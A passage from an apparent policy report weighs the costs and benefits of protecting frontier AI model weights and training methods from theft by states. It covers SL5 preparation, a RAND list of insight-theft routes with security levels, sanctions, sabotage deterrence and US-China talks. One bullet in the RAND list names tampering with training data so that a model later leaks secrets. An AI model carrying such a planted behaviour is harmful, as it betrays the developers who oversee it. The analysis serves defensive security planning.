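### Arguments about state-proof security

#### Preparing before the need arises

Like the SL5 task force, Nevo wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 before they need it, because a model could become critical to national security sooner than anyone could prepare the necessary buildings and chips.

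This argument is sound if the option is cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose preparation costs $2 billion and the theft of a truly dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm. If preparation lowers the chance of theft by 40 percentage points, it prevents $20 billion of expected harm when such a model appears. Preparation is therefore worth its cost if the chance of such a model appearing is above 10 per cent.

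The option may be harder to use than Nevo suggests. The draft standard allows six months for the switch, which is longer than the four-month lead over open-weight models. By the time the developer finished, the model might have little commercial value left, although the switch would still protect its successors. Someone also has to decide to switch, and a company in a close race will want to delay. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require it.

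#### Concentrating on the weights

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that AI systems can't be protected from capable states, or that protecting them would slow companies down too much. He agrees with much of this. He writes that a measure that halved a company's research speed would be untenable, and that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many foreign researchers whom American companies depend on.

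But he thinks protecting weights is realistic, because they are large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He compares them to the most important private keys on the internet, which their owners routinely keep safe even though they would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Nuclear weapons also have to be both secure and ready for use. He wants to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

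Neither comparison fits well, because a popular model runs on thousands of chips all day. The goal is more useful because it gives attackers a reason to stop. Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A state would have little reason to steal a model if it could train an equivalent one for less, but a state that cannot get enough chips for training might pay much more to steal one.

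#### Doubts about any system in use

Doubters can point to Stuxnet, which sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz although Iran had gone to great lengths to protect it. If Iran could not protect an isolated plant, they can argue, a company that serves millions of strangers is unlikely to do better. The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think today's commercial security products cannot protect any internet-connected system from a state.

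Natanz is good evidence that isolation can fail, but the attackers only had to get a small program in. Stealing a model means getting terabytes out, which gives the defender more chances to notice. Imperfect security can also be worth buying. Cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 40 per cent would be worth $1 billion if a theft cost $10 billion. The doubters' argument is much stronger against a $10 billion security programme than against the cheaper measures that most developers could take first.

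#### Openness and speed

Other critics think a country gains more from sharing its models than from guarding them. In an open letter in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure. He concluded that keeping models closed would deny them to start-ups and universities but not to hostile states. This argument is persuasive only if theft is almost certain, because publishing a model's weights gives every state and criminal group access to them, while keeping them closed risks theft by one state.

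IFP, an American think tank, doubts that secrecy will last because it expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview within months. It concludes that strengthening the systems under attack is the main realistic defence. It cites the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models could already detect many of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE first isolated the relevant code, and finding that code is a large part of the work. A delay of a few months can also give defenders enough time to repair many flaws.

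The argument for speed is easier to quantify. Suppose a country leads by four months, and strict security slows its research by 10 per cent. After a year, it has lost 1.2 months of its lead to the slowdown. If the security also makes a theft that would wipe out the lead 40 percentage points less likely, it saves 1.6 months on average. The security is then worth having, but it would not be if it slowed research by 14 per cent. Since nobody has measured how much strict security slows research, both sides can claim that the calculation supports them.

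### When the method escapes

Guarding a model's file may achieve little if a rival learns how to make a similar model itself. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate the value of research ideas from the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold improvement each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of ideas could therefore train a $1 billion model for about a third of the price, and could reuse the ideas on its next model.

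Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen methods are therefore most valuable to the states closest to the frontier, although a less capable thief could sell them.

The RAND study lists 44 ways to steal ideas. Most come from the earlier list for weights, but six are new:

- drawing ideas out of staff in conversation;
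- getting them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- doing so from inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

None of these requires moving a large file. The 20 experts who took part rated several attacks as feasible even for an amateur, mostly because the attacks exploit the defender's carelessness. Some of the most valuable ideas are also simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

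The study sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), which match the same five grades of attacker.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
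| ISL4 | Soundproof rooms; strict limits on foreign travel; staff must report relationships | Likely to change how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe |

Dividing research into compartments is the main defence, because a spy who recruits one researcher then learns only part of the method. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and at ISL5 nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The experts largely agreed that defending against states required strong measures and that these would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs.

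Protecting the weights is also worth less if the method behind the model might leak. Suppose there is an even chance that it leaks, and that a rival who has it can do $6 billion of the $10 billion damage without the weights. If the method leaks, stealing the weights adds only $4 billion. The average loss that weight security can prevent then falls from $10 billion to $7 billion, and the most that security is worth falls from $4 billion to $2.8 billion.

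Brundage suspects that protecting most ideas would cost too much. He would concentrate on protecting weights, because ideas are valuable only when someone uses them on hardware to produce or run a model. The RAND study allows for a compromise, with a developer protecting its weights at SL4 and its ideas at ISL2. This seems sensible for most developers, because the first two ISLs cost little and protecting the weights also hides some of the ideas. A thief who studied the weights could learn about the training method.

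### What governments can do

#### Standards and shared intelligence

A compulsory standard would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. IFP suggests introducing one through the electricity supply. Data centres wait a long time for a grid connection, so the American energy regulator, FERC, could offer faster connections to those that adopt binding security controls and can reduce their consumption when asked. But the controls would cover systems that affect the grid, such as power management and cooling, and would do little directly to protect model weights.

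IFP expects even these rules to impose no enforceable duties before 2028. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued security guidance that is voluntary for data centres. If AI hacking ability doubles every five months, the rate IFP cites, it would double about four times between May 2026 and the start of 2028.

Sharing intelligence is cheaper and can begin sooner. The Cipher Brief recommends that spy agencies warn developers about attacks and learn what unreleased models can do, because Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about those models than American leaders do. The September advisory on distillation shows that agencies are willing to name companies and describe methods, though it came almost two years after the campaigns began.

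Nevo goes further and wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. This may be the most useful proposal, because it would replace guesses about p1 with evidence. The agencies might be reluctant to use up valuable secret tools on an exercise, and developers would have to trust the agencies with whatever they found.

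#### Sanctions and prosecution

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Linwei Ding founded while he worked for Google. It also sanctioned the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. A law from January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds.

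The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The Straits Times reports in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and is trying to get the sanctions lifted. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of Ding's espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

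Sanctions like these could make investors more careful about founders who boast about what they learned at a previous employer. They would have little effect on an intelligence service that ran a stolen model in secret. Before anyone can impose them, the victim has to discover the theft and identify the thief.

They are also awkward to use against distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* notes that the practice is not illegal in itself. When American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not used its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, against any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

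Restrictions on chips reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. But a shortage of chips may also make theft more attractive, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. China could also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* lists gallium, germanium and antimony among the minerals whose export to the United States China could ban again. Such a ban would hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

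#### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. This threat should discourage any state from trying.

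The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other's AI progress reliably, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Bombing a data centre would also leave any copies of the weights elsewhere intact, and could start a war.

Deterrence of this kind fits poorly with state-proof security, because it requires rivals to be able to see into and damage each other's projects, and a successful SL5 facility would prevent both. It is also meant to deter a state's bid for dominance rather than theft. A victim could threaten to sabotage any data centre that ran its stolen model, but it would have to know which data centre was running it. No government appears to have publicly adopted the idea as policy.

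#### Agreements between the United States and China

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, starting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel's value depends on details that were still missing in mid-November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model would count as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

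The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. None of these commitments concerns the theft of models.

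In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also did not cover espionage for national security, and any government could give national security as its reason for wanting a frontier model.

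A narrower agreement might be easier to keep. Each government could promise to warn the other through the new channel if it learned that a criminal or terrorist group had stolen a model that could help the group build weapons. Both would want such warnings, and neither would have to give up spying. A state that failed to give a warning might itself be attacked by the group.
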